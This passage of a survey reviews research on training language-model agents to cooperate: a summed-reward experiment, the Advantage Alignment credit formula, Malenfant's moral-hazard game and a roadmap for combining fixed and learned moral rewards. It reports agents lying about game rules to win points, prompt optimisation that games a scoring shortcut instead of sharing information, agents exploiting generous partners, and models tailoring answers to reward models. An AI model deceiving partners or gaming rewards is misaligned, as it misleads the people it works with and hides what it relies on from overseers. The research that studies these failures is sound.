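Agents trained on the summed reward performed almost perfectly with a partner of the same kind. They had to read their hands, communicate and divide the coins sensibly, and couldn't have succeeded by always preferring one word, so this is better evidence than the main experiment that a language model can learn to maximise a combined payoff.

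Against a self-interested partner, the same agents earned less than they would have by defecting. The partner exploited them as unconditional cooperators. A short horizon can't explain this, because the training counted later rounds. The agents had only played partners who were also maximising the sum, so they had no chance to learn that refusing to cooperate with a greedy partner might restore cooperation. Training them against a mixture of greedy and responsive partners would show whether a utilitarian agent can learn to retaliate on its own.

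#### How Advantage Alignment works

Advantage Alignment keeps each agent's own points as its goal but changes how training gives credit to its moves. Let *A* be the agent's advantage from a move, which is how much better it did from that round onwards than in comparable games. Let *B* be the partner's advantage in the same round. The move's credit is

*A* + *w* × *B*,

where *w* is proportional to the sum of the agent's own advantages in earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting most.

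Training favours moves that help the partner when the game has been going well for the agent (*w* is positive) and moves that hurt the partner when it has been going badly (*w* is negative). In a simplified case where the agent loses 1 point by cooperating and the partner gains 3, the credit for cooperating is 3*w* − 1, as it was for an agent that valued its partner's points at a fixed weight. But *w* now depends on how the agent has fared, so training with a single formula can teach the agent to cooperate with a good partner and defect against a bad one.

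The formula is derived from the assumption that the partner is more likely to make moves that give it a high payoff. A self-interested agent therefore has a reason to make cooperation benefit the partner, even if it doesn't care about the partner. Training requires both agents' advantages, but the finished agent doesn't need them.

Agents trained with Advantage Alignment earned nearly as much against a greedy partner as two greedy agents earn from each other. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated with cooperators and lost only the first round to a defector. Piche and colleagues also trained new self-interested agents to beat fixed opponents. Against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to reason only briefly, the new agents learned to take most of the points, sometimes by lying about which hand beats which. Against the Advantage Alignment agents, they learned to cooperate.

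The last row of the table shows that the Advantage Alignment agents took more than their share against generous partners. They were trained without a moral reward, and nothing else in their training discouraged this. A penalty for betrayal might correct it, but Piche and colleagues did not test adding one.

The method is also less reliable than its average results suggest. In the coin game, two of the eight training runs ended in constant greedy play. All the successful results come from Qwen-2.5. Three attempts with another model, Olmo3, broke down into malformed text, though the researchers had not adjusted the settings for that model.

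Piche and colleagues compared training with prompting, which had failed in the main experiment. They told an untrained model to play tit-for-tat and explained what this meant in each game. The instruction worked reasonably well in the iterated prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the coin game or in a similar game without messages. A clear prompt may therefore be enough for the simplest game, but training seems more useful when the agent has to work out what cooperation requires.

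### Team success without helping

Rewarding agents for a shared result can also fail to produce the cooperation the designer intended. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) built a game in which each of two agents must avoid a hidden unsafe option. Only the other agent can discover which option is unsafe, and it loses points by doing so. The intended solution is for each agent to accept this loss, warn its partner and use the warning it receives.

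Malenfant tried several ways of improving the models' play, some of which changed their weights. An automatic method called GEPA left the weights unchanged and repeatedly rewrote a model's instructions to raise its score, half of which depended on the team's success. With Muse Spark 1.1, the team's success rate rose from 22.2 percent to 100 percent, while the share of cases in which the agents paid to look fell from 51.1 percent to 0.3 percent. The new instructions exploited the fact that the unsafe option always had the highest visible value.

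The scoring made the shortcut attractive. To get information, an agent had to give up the chance to earn a separate reward for its own work. The score was 0.55 if both agents followed the intended plan perfectly, but 1 if they did their own work and guessed the unsafe options correctly.

The agents were arguably right not to buy information they no longer needed. But when Malenfant changed the pattern without changing the instructions, success fell to 12.5 percent if the visible values no longer predicted which option was unsafe, and to zero if the lowest-valued option was unsafe. As with the utilitarian model that kept cooperating when defecting would have helped both players, it was not clear from a perfect training score what the agents were relying on.

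Malenfant's solution is to optimise the instructions on pairs of cases that look identical but have different unsafe options. An agent can't solve both cases by following a visible pattern, so it has to obtain the information. With this method, Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 followed the intended plan almost perfectly under all three patterns. Smaller models also kept looking for information but often failed to use the warnings they received.

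### Joining fixed and learned rewards

In *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) concede that fixed intrinsic rewards are simple, inflexible and unable to adapt to users with different values. They suggest combining these rewards with reward models learned from people's preferences. The fixed rewards would provide a foundation that anyone can inspect, and the learned models would adjust the agent to a particular user's moral preferences.

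This is a position paper and does not test the combination it argues for. Simply adding the two rewards would bring back the problem of a penalty that a large enough gain can outweigh. If betraying a partner loses 3 points but the learned model gives 5 more points to the answer that does so, because users like what they gain from it, training will favour betrayal. A strict ranking or a constraint would keep the fixed rule in force but lose some of the flexibility that the learned part is supposed to add. The learned part would also need checks against people's actual judgments, since a model can learn to tailor its answers to a reward model in the same ways as to a judge.
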